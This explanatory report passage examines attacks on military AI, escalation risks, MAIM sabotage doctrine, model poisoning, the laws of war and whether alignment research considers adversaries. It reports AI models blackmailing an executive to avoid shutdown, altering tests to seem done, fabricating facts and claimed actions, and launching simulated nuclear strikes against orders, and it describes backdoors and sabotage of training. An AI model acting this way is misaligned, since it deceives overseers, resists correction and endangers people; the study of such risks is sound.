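The opposite mistake is to accept a false excuse. A state could order a limited strike, see how its rival responds, and blame the software if the response is too strong. Doing this repeatedly would make even true excuses less believable. A doubtful excuse can still be useful, because a government that wants to avoid a war can pretend to believe it. To prove that a failure was real, a state would have to share logs or even the model itself, which could show its rival how to cause another.

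*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that tested how much the identity of the culprit matters. The exercise was designed for 10 to 16 players, who took the roles of senior American national security officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack that nobody could attribute. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

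The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. They wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly, and many noted that most people who could do this work for private companies. Four runs with American players cannot show how a real government would respond, let alone China's. But the result makes sense, because threatening China would not stop a rogue AI, and asking China to help shut one down would seem absurd if China had launched the attack.

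### A third party that provokes two others

Uncertainty about who caused a failure could help anyone who would benefit from a war between two other states. Cold War strategists called a war provoked by a third party a catalytic war. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, revived the idea in a 2021 article, arguing that AI and related technologies could make it easier for a third party to draw nuclear powers into a conflict.

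Suppose a third state, Corda, wants Arvia and Bresk to weaken each other. During their crisis, Corda alters Bresk's air-defence model and leaves traces of Arvian hacking tools. The battery shoots down the plane as before, but now Arvia truthfully denies tampering with anything. Bresk investigates, finds the traces, and concludes that Arvia is lying.

Gartzke and Lindsay expect attribution to be fairly easy in a nuclear crisis because the crisis reduces the number of plausible suspects. Corda would exploit this. They also note that blaming the wrong state for such an operation could have severe consequences.

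Hoffman warns that a third party can discover and use a backdoor left by an earlier attacker. He also warns that sabotaging the defences of a rival's critical infrastructure could expose it to a third party whose attack sets off a crisis. A third party could also spread false information to the public. Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* warns that public anger could push inexperienced or thin-skinned leaders towards escalation, but acknowledges that the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis has not been tested empirically.

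Catalytic war is still hard to start on purpose. Corda needs access to the right system at the right moment, and it has to stay hidden from two intelligence services that are looking hard for a culprit. Both governments have to react as it hopes. If they discover the plot, they may unite against Corda. Even if the plot stays secret, Corda may suffer from the nuclear war it started. A small group with little to lose would worry less about the consequences but would find the operation much harder.

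### Nuclear warning and command

Mistakes matter most in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Machine learning played no part in the incident, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses it to show what AI could change. An AI warning system would have to train largely on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Adversaries or third parties might hack or spoof it. An officer in Petrov's position who had learned to trust the system might also be less likely to look for an error.

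Suppose a warning system checks its data once a minute, raises a false alarm in one check out of a million, and never misses a real attack. Over a week, it has about a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If the chance of a real attack in an ordinary week is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and the officer on duty should doubt it. In a crisis week with a 5% chance of attack, an alarm is about 83% likely to be real. If there is also a 5% chance that somebody fakes an alarm that week, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 45%, but an officer who hasn't considered a fake will still believe it is 83%. Someone planning to fake an alarm would therefore choose a week when people are already inclined to believe one.

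Causing such an alarm would be difficult. Gartzke and Lindsay report that the American warning centre has produced false alarms because of faulty components and, once, because somebody loaded a training tape into the live system. An attacker could presumably cause a false alarm on purpose, but would need excellent intelligence and have to avoid detection. The centre also discovered its own mistakes in time.

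Attackers may disrupt decision-making just by making officials doubt their data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which drew on interviews, panels and a tabletop exercise, calls this a "liar's dividend". Once leaders know that somebody may have poisoned the data, they may be unable to make a decision, or may escalate unintentionally.

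No government seems likely to let AI launch nuclear weapons by itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions about nuclear use. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the greater danger is that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines could lead people to decide to launch them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry about existing AI overwhelming leaders with information, speeding up escalation and amplifying leaders' blind spots.

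A promise to keep people in charge of launches also barely covers the software that informs their decisions. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh, for *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command. Meanwhile, Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's programme for connecting its forces relies on AI to make sense of incoming data, and that one of the programme's priorities is to include nuclear command and communications.

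Horowitz expects states to take the biggest risks with AI when they doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike. A state confident of retaliating can wait for better information, but one that fears losing its missiles has reason to automate its warnings or let local commanders launch. This suggests a cycle in which attacks on a state's command systems could push it towards automation, giving attackers more AI to target.

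### What has happened so far

Cyber conflict has so far been much calmer than these scenarios. Hoffman acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked forceful responses. No government used military force even in response to NotPetya. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, discusses the observation that cyber conflicts have escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. Many researchers argue that the effects have usually been small and reversible, and cyber attacks played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Cyber attacks may even act as a "pressure release valve" by giving an angry government a way to respond without killing anyone.

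The lack of escalation so far is good evidence about the kind of operations that states have already carried out. It is weaker evidence about attacks on AI during a nuclear crisis, because states chose most of these past operations expecting that the victim would not respond with force.

AI may also weaken the limits on cyber operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) agrees that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He attributes this mainly to a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to relieve.

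### Why doubt can make leaders cautious

Leaders who discover that their systems have been compromised may also become more careful. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that such leaders learn that the balance of power is worse than they thought, which could encourage them to accept a settlement. In the fictional crisis, Bresk's leaders should doubt their own first strike as well as their ability to retaliate. If these doubts raise F from 60 to 90 and W from 100 to 150, the threshold for striking first stays at 60%. CSET's path to deliberate escalation is therefore most likely when leaders believe that their forces still work today but may not work tomorrow.

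Horowitz adds that armies want systems that work and usually test them strictly. Many predictions of disaster assume that armies will act against their own interests, for instance by giving AI control of nuclear escalation. But users may trust a new technology too much at first and too little a decade later. If so, AI systems are most dangerous soon after an army adopts them.

The wargame study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* found that overconfidence was a greater danger than awareness of one's own weaknesses. Players who could exploit flaws in an enemy's nuclear command system were tempted to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. Knowing about flaws in their own system also encouraged players to delegate launch authority or automate, but this effect was secondary. The result supports Gartzke and Lindsay's concern about a secret advantage more than the fear that a compromised state will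 panic. However, the game dealt with nuclear command networks, and a flaw in an AI model might be harder to understand or repair.

### Wargames with AI players

Several recent experiments have put AI models in charge of fictional states. Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). They could announce one action and then take another, and they remembered earlier shocks. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) reports that they attempted both deception and intimidation. Fujimoto and Benz describe two earlier experiments that also found escalation. In the 2024 experiment, all five models tested tended to escalate, though peaceful actions were still more common. In the 2025 experiment, some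 of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players choose their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again in a second version that gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon launched.

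They do not claim to know what causes the escalation, because they ran each version only a few times and their game allowed any move, whereas Payne's offered a menu. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in an essay for War on the Rocks, blame training data that contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear threats than about calming a crisis. They also stress that wargames are valuable for what they reveal about human players, and that a game between models cannot replace this.

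If a decision-support system's objectives matter as much as League and Dawson suspect, they are an attractive target. Altering one line of the system's instructions might do more harm than feeding it a hundred false reports. An opponent would have little reason to do this unless it hoped to provoke a blunder, but it would suit a third party trying to start a catalytic war.

Exercises with people have mostly tested the pressure to act quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who thought that whoever got human-level AI first would benefit favoured more aggressive responses. Carrying these out would have meant bypassing the American government's usual procedures. In a 2026 US Army exercise, executives from 14 technology companies and staff from the military's Cyber Command faced AI-driven attacks that adapted faster than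 human defenders could. Afterwards, according to Breaking Defense, the Army's main cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, asked whether people should be less involved in cyber defence during a conflict than in peacetime.

None of these games compared the same crisis with and without a compromised AI system, so they do not directly test CSET's three paths. A better experiment would give many human teams the same crisis and the same AI adviser, secretly corrupt the adviser for some teams, and tell others that theirs may be compromised. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) makes a broader case for experimental wargames, because nobody can study a nuclear war directly and military AI systems are classified.

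## Whether states should attack each other's AI: deterrence, law and restraint

Attacks on AI can push a crisis towards a war that neither side wants, so some strategists want fewer of them. Others think the threat of such attacks could prevent a worse disaster, or that a state would be foolish to give up a useful weapon.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for threatening a rival's AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

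A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to disarm everyone else, perhaps even nuclear powers. If the state loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including that state's allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a project that is close to succeeding, even without knowing which of these would happen. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such a project, and think the prospect of sabotage could persuade every state to hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

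The proposal's main attraction is that its simplest form requires neither trust nor a treaty. The threat is also credible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most AI companies have lax security.

A worried state would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then use hackers or insiders to covertly degrade the training, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down before anybody dies.

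Each state has to see what the other is building, and see it early. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without people. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level its breakout time. Sabotage can prevent a breakout only if

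t_detect + t_decide + t_sabotage < t_breakout

Suppose spies need two months to notice a recursion, leaders need one month to decide, and the attack takes another month. The response then takes four months, so the threat works against a recursion that lasts a year but not against one that lasts six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis replies that some people find a much faster recursion plausible, and that a red line so close to the danger leaves little margin for error.

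Barnett and Scher also point out that security has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to look in and interfere.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Let V be what a state expects to gain by completing its project, b the probability that sabotage stops it, and K what the state then loses beyond what it would have lost by holding back. Racing is worthwhile if

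(1 − b) · V > b · K

Suppose a state values finishing its AI project, rather than halting it, at 100. If a rival's sabotage has a 90% chance of succeeding, the threat deters the state only if being sabotaged would leave it more than about 11 worse off than halting. If the chance is 50%, that extra loss has to exceed 100. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival wreck it. The extra loss would then be near zero, and only sabotage that was certain to succeed would deter the state.

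Abecassis doubts that sabotage can be made nearly certain to work, because developers track a model's performance during training and can restore an earlier copy of the weights. If a run needs 100 days of progress and a saboteur destroys five days' work every 20 days, the run still finishes, in about 133 days. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both kept going. To deter a determined state, a rival would have to raise K by threatening things other than the project, which makes war more likely.

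Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway, because repeated interference would slow the state down, force it to spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable reply, but it defends the weaker claim that MAIM can slow a race rather than prevent one. A better defence may be that V depends on the risk of losing control. Leaders who think they have a 30% chance of losing control of their own system should expect to gain much less from it, so a modest threat may be enough to stop them. The threat would be least effective against reckless leaders, even though they are the most important to stop.

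Other critics doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might need to hit far fewer to stop one training run, though the developer could move the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that America's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear strike.

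States would also have trouble knowing when to attack. The share of AI research that AI does can rise a little every month, with no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague limits. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has tested the limit. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas a rival may not notice that a company has automated its research. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to detect such changes. Abecassis objects that this is circular, since a state would need to threaten an attack to obtain inspections, and would need inspections to make the threat believable.

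Mazarr most fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's laboratories for a reason to strike. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, goes further and says that mutual sabotage never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. That can't be literally true of a game with a finite number of players and choices, because John Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium. But the equilibrium may require the players to choose at random whether to attack.

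Hendrycks and Khoja say that such complaints are really about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without a doctrine of sabotage. They are right about the temptation, but the doctrine also requires states to prepare attacks in advance, and Hoffman's work on early intrusions suggests that these preparations are themselves dangerous.

### Stuxnet as a precedent

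Stuxnet is the obvious precedent for covertly sabotaging a strategic project. The malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the computers that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them broke, while replaying normal readings so that the operators would not notice they were losing control of the plant.

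Stuxnet was precisely targeted. It infected tens of thousands of computers but did damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so most of its accidental victims suffered little. It also did not start a war. Supporters of sabotage can reasonably cite both facts in its favor.

Stuxnet had much less strategic effect than its fame suggests. Abecassis cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence for a serious delay was inconclusive, and that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, which made later sabotage harder.

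Stuxnet is an imperfect model for MAIM. It depended on secrecy, and Gartzke and Lindsay argue that secret weapons deter poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who attacked, but it does require other states to believe that someone will attack. Iran also lacked the means China has to strike back at the United States.

The physical difference between centrifuges and AI models matters most for loss of control, because a model that somebody has tampered with, unlike a broken centrifuge, may still run, pass its tests and go into service.

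### Poisoning military AI in peacetime

Covert poisoning of military AI has a simpler purpose, to make an enemy's weapons work badly. In the Lieber Institute's post, Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should start this poisoning before any war. An army that corrupts a rival's targeting model during training may never have to destroy the drones that use it. The operation may save soldiers' lives without a shot being fired, and it costs little compared with the search for corrupted data that it forces on the rival.

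Conti bases the legal case on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning unacknowledged government activities to influence conditions abroad. The president must make a formal finding that the action is needed and notify Congress. Conti would also have planners voluntarily follow the law of war in peacetime. They would, for instance, poison a model that recognises tanks but not one that runs a hospital. They would also design the fault to appear only in clearly defined military situations.

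Conti acknowledges the limits of this argument. Poisoning can make a misidentification more likely but can't guarantee it. The United States is also vulnerable, because its military relies partly on open-source, commercial and foreign data. And if a corrupted system kills civilians, the enemy may blame the United States.

Conti's argument is weakest on what happens after the attack. Conti expects that an enemy may keep using a system it knows to be faulty, and counts the resulting delays and misfires as a benefit. But misfires can harm civilians. Planners who poison a model in peacetime can't know where it will be used years later, so they can hardly weigh that harm against the military advantage, as Conti wants them to.

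Title 50 also determines only whether an operation is legal under American law. States disagree about whether a peacetime hack that breaks nothing violates another country's sovereignty. Britain has argued that international law contains no separate rule against such hacks, while France has argued that it does.

### What sabotage does to the risk of losing control

Sabotage can reduce the risk of losing control by delaying a dangerous project, if somebody uses the extra time to make it safer. Barnett and Scher, who consider human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon, rate four possible futures by judgment rather than measurement.

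| Future | Risk of loss of control | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| States build the means to halt AI development together, then do so | Low | Low |
| The US government races for dominance | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | Medium |
| States hold AI back by threatening sabotage | Medium | High |

Even these pessimists think loss of control would be less likely under threats of sabotage than in a race. They add that the threats would leave alignment unsolved. Two states that had stopped trying to dominate each other could still rush ahead for economic reasons and build AI they could not control.

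Actual sabotage could also increase the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend three of those months on safety tests. An attack that delays it by five months cuts its lead to one month. Running the tests would now put it behind its rival, so it may well drop them.

An attacker may also damage the safety work directly. Someone who degrades a training run can't easily choose which abilities suffer, so the model may lose its caution as well as its skill at mathematics. In the emergent misalignment experiments, tampering only with code examples led to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Developers who suspect sabotage can also blame it for any worrying result, such as a model lying to its testers, when the model may have become misaligned without any interference.

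Fear of attack also encourages secrecy. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, make their progress difficult for rivals to assess and threaten massive retaliation. This might keep out saboteurs, but it could also keep out independent safety researchers and inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid drastic hardening because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance.

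Cutting a data centre's power stops the training without changing the saved weights, but the attack is visible and may provoke a missile strike. Covertly corrupting the training is less likely to start a war but more likely to leave behind a system that nobody understands. MAIM's escalation ladder begins with the methods that carry the least political risk, but those methods may be the most likely to cause a loss of control.

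### Who answers when a deceived weapon kills civilians

The law of armed conflict has always allowed armies to deceive each other. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, expressly permits camouflage and decoys. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules. Deception is illegal when, for example, soldiers pretend to be civilians in order to kill.

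Most of the protocol's duties to protect civilians fall on whoever carries out an attack, which it defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". That normally means the side that fires the weapon. The duties are harder to assign when the other side has caused the weapon to pick the wrong target. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), an article on countermeasures against AI, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposes that legal responsibility should pass to whoever used the countermeasure, depending on the harm they could foresee.

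By this test, a soldier who wears a pattern that makes a drone overlook them is using camouflage. Someone who paints military insignia on civilian buses, as in Puscas's story, can foresee what will happen and should answer for it as an attacker would. The case is harder when defenders jam a missile and it loses its target above a town. Their responsibility then depends largely on what they knew about how such a missile behaves after losing its target, and they may know very little about an enemy's secret AI.

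The side that fired is not automatically excused, because it must do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Lawyers judge its decision by the information reasonably available at the time, so officers who had no sign of tampering may have done nothing wrong. They would share the blame if they had ignored a warning that their model was compromised. Criminal guilt is narrower than a state's responsibility, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would therefore have a better case against the person who steered the strike towards the buses than against the officers who believed what the screen showed.

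All this assumes that investigators can tell an attack from an accident, which the logs may not allow.

### When an army may corrupt civilian data

The law is easier to apply to physical attacks on data centres. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) gives the standard test, under which civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software could meet this test. The attacker would still have to take precautions and weigh the harm to hospitals and banks that use the same machines.

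Armies are already testing these rules, and Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examine the legal questions raised by Russian and Ukrainian attacks in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) found that the public record did not establish that the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities were lawful. Defenders have duties too, and Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime choices about where to put data centres may determine how much danger civilians face later.

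Corrupting data without touching the building is harder to judge, because lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an "object". Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, thought that it did not. On that view, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not protect a civilian database as such, and an army may falsify the records if doing so causes no physical harm or loss of function. Medical data has special protection. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* supports the rival view that data is an object. A weapons log could then be a lawful target, but a shipping register could be one only if its use made it a military objective.

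Even on the first view, foreseeable physical consequences count. If an army adds false ships to a public tracking system to confuse an enemy's AI, and a tanker runs aground trying to avoid one, the army can't defend itself by saying it only changed data. The hardest cases are those where military and civilian records share a server. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* describes a hypothetical case in which Ukraine considers deleting data that feeds Russian weapons, which would probably erase civilian data too.

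### The case for restraint

CSET proposes that the United States commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and encourage China to do the same. It also recommends that the two countries explain their safeguards to each other and work together on technical protections. The commitment to restraint would still allow a military to fool a drone in battle. It would mainly rule out attacks such as tampering with nuclear warning software, which a responsible government should not want to carry out anyway.

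A promise not to attack another state's AI would be hard to verify. Rivals can count a state's missile silos from space, but the state can't prove that it has no hidden access to their networks. It is also unclear what the promise would cover, since tampering with one model can affect several systems, as in the fictional crisis between Arvia and Bresk. A promise could still change behaviour, because officials would need a reason to break it and would face consequences if the breach were discovered.

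Mazarr goes further, proposing that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment will justify a preventive war. The United States, Mazarr argues, should keep up in AI, watch its rivals closely, and disperse and protect its own systems so that nobody can disable them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first.

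Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs AI projects that a rival can reach. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that both sides would stay vulnerable. Mazarr's approach is safer if AI improves gradually, but if a recursion could give one state an overwhelming lead within months, protected data centres would make the recursion harder to stop. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint in developing frontier AI is rational for both the United States and China. Such restraint offers a way around the choice between resilience and MAIM, because each country would have less to fear from the other's projects and so less reason to attack them.

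### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House and Chinese State Council statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use nearly the same wording, but the American version calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither version defines an incident or mentions attacks on AI systems. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

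Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account said that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks included this. Even with a person involved, an adversary could still deceive the software that person uses.

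Older agreements do little more. In 2015, a United Nations expert group that included both countries recommended that states not use cyberattacks to damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is voluntary, and it would protect an AI system only if it counted as part of that infrastructure. The 2023 American-led political declaration on military AI concerns how states build and use their own systems.

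The most useful model may be a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It required each country to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile warning systems, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The new incident channel could carry similar warnings about AI, but neither government has publicly promised to send them.

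## Whether alignment research assumes a benign environment

Diplomacy gives AI systems little protection from attack, so a lot depends on whether the people who build and test them expect one. Critics say that alignment researchers do not. They could mean that researchers define their subject to exclude attackers, that they run experiments in which nobody attacks, or that they call a system safe when they have only shown that it is safe when nobody attacks it. A field can sensibly leave attackers to other specialists. Unqualified safety claims would be the most serious fault, because an army that trusts one will use the system where it has enemies.

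### Attackers in the definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, is about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviours that arise because developers specified the wrong objective, trained the system carelessly or made some other mistake in building it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on security but were discussing a different class of problem. This was a reasonable division of labour, and it does not mean they assumed that AI systems would never be attacked.

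Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. Induced failures fall on both sides of this division. The paper illustrates the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob along with a checksum, a number calculated from the message. If noise garbles the message, Bob's own calculation gives a different number, so he knows something went wrong. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To catch the eavesdropper, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. A clean record on randomly chosen tests has much the same limit as a checksum, because it is good evidence that a system will withstand accidents but not that it will withstand an opponent.

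Lin and colleagues describe a safe system as one that avoids harm even in "unpredictable non-adversarial environments". This definition assumes that nobody is attacking the system. But they recognise that security failures can cause safety failures, and vice versa. A hacker who hijacks a car can make it crash, and a model that is too trusting is easier to hijack. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Qi and colleagues make a similar point and want risk assessments to include security objectives.

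Google DeepMind's researchers give more consideration to adversaries. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks partly by who has bad intentions: the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and nobody in mistakes, where the AI causes harm without realising it. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harm from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and set mistakes aside partly because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary.

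A model with a planted loyalty would fit Shah and colleagues' broad notion of misalignment, since it would knowingly act against its developer's wishes. The painted buses in Puscas's story are harder to place. No user asks for harm and the model does not know that it is wrong, so this counts as a mistake. But an adversary caused it, so the reason for setting mistakes aside does not apply. Shah and colleagues say that their groups of risks overlap and do not cover everything, so they would probably accept this as a gap.

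### Attackers in the experiments

By 2026, some alignment researchers were testing against attackers. FAR AI's researchers helped break the Go programs, and Anthropic's alignment researchers built the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing the model's tests and risks, reported how often persistent attackers succeeded.

Tests for misalignment more often leave out the attacker. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Withers, Kim and Chiu for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises two recent system cards. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that resembled real use and found that it sometimes knowingly made up facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not done. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests so that it seemed to have completed a coding task. These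 results show how a model behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it, but an army would also want to know how much worse it behaves under attack.

One well-known experiment comes close to answering whether alignment research assumes a benign environment. In June 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the email of a fictional company, where they could discover that an executive was having an affair. When faced with being shut down, leading models regularly blackmailed the executive. Critics objected that so many cues for blackmail would rarely come together in real life. That is fair if the cues appear by chance, but an opponent who can email an agent could arrange many of them on purpose. The opponent would still need to know which cues work and have something to gain from the result.

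### Attackers in the safety claims

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have adopted the term but dropped much of its meaning. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They note that aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and that nobody could certify a "generic" vehicle. If an AI company does not say where its model will operate, nobody can tell which attackers its safety case has to cover.

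They also object to vague claims in the companies' safety frameworks, such as that a model will not "autonomously" try to undermine safety measures. A model that sabotages its owner's safeguards only when an outsider tells it to would still satisfy this claim. The companies have separate measures against theft and misuse, so the claim may be true, but a buyer could easily take it to mean more than it does.

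The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. Khlaaf and Myers West write that in AI the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. A company can do this thoroughly without learning whether its staff would notice an intruder changing the training data.

Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet numerical thresholds like those engineers use for other dangerous systems. On one common scale, the strictest level allows a safety function to fail between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed, and the loosest between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Against the strong attacks in its system card, Claude Opus 4.5 would meet the loosest level if the attacker had one attempt, but no level if the attacker had 100. Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case for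 stated thresholds, but the older standards also need a threat model, because a threshold means little until somebody specifies how the demands on the system arise and how often an opponent may try.

Shah and colleagues include an attacker in their safety cases for misuse, where a developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that a red team tried hard to elicit it and failed. They would give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in more effort. They acknowledge that more research is needed to turn the difficulty of an attack into an estimate of overall risk. However, the attacker in these cases is a user who wants dangerous help from the model. A safety case that covers someone who wants the model to fail its own user would need a different argument.

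When companies plan for hostile states, they have mostly thought about theft. Banerjee and Aarne point out that companies already protect the availability of their models because outages cost money, and that RAND has published a detailed framework for keeping weights secret, but they knew of no equivalent for integrity, meaning freedom from tampering. Some specialists who came to AI from cyber security similarly complain that AI safety circles ignored security for years, and now often use the word to mean stopping China from stealing American models.

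This is the best argument for the charge that alignment research assumes a benign environment, because securing servers does not stop a model from following instructions planted in an email. But the argument relies on the judgment of people who work on the neglected problem, and nobody has measured how neglected it is. The many studies of poisoning and hijacking from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it is becoming less neglected.

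### Security mindset

Some of the founders of alignment research took their way of thinking from computer security, which counts against the claim that the field assumes a benign environment. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from security mindset. Someone with a security mindset looks for the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and designs the system so that it no longer needs them.

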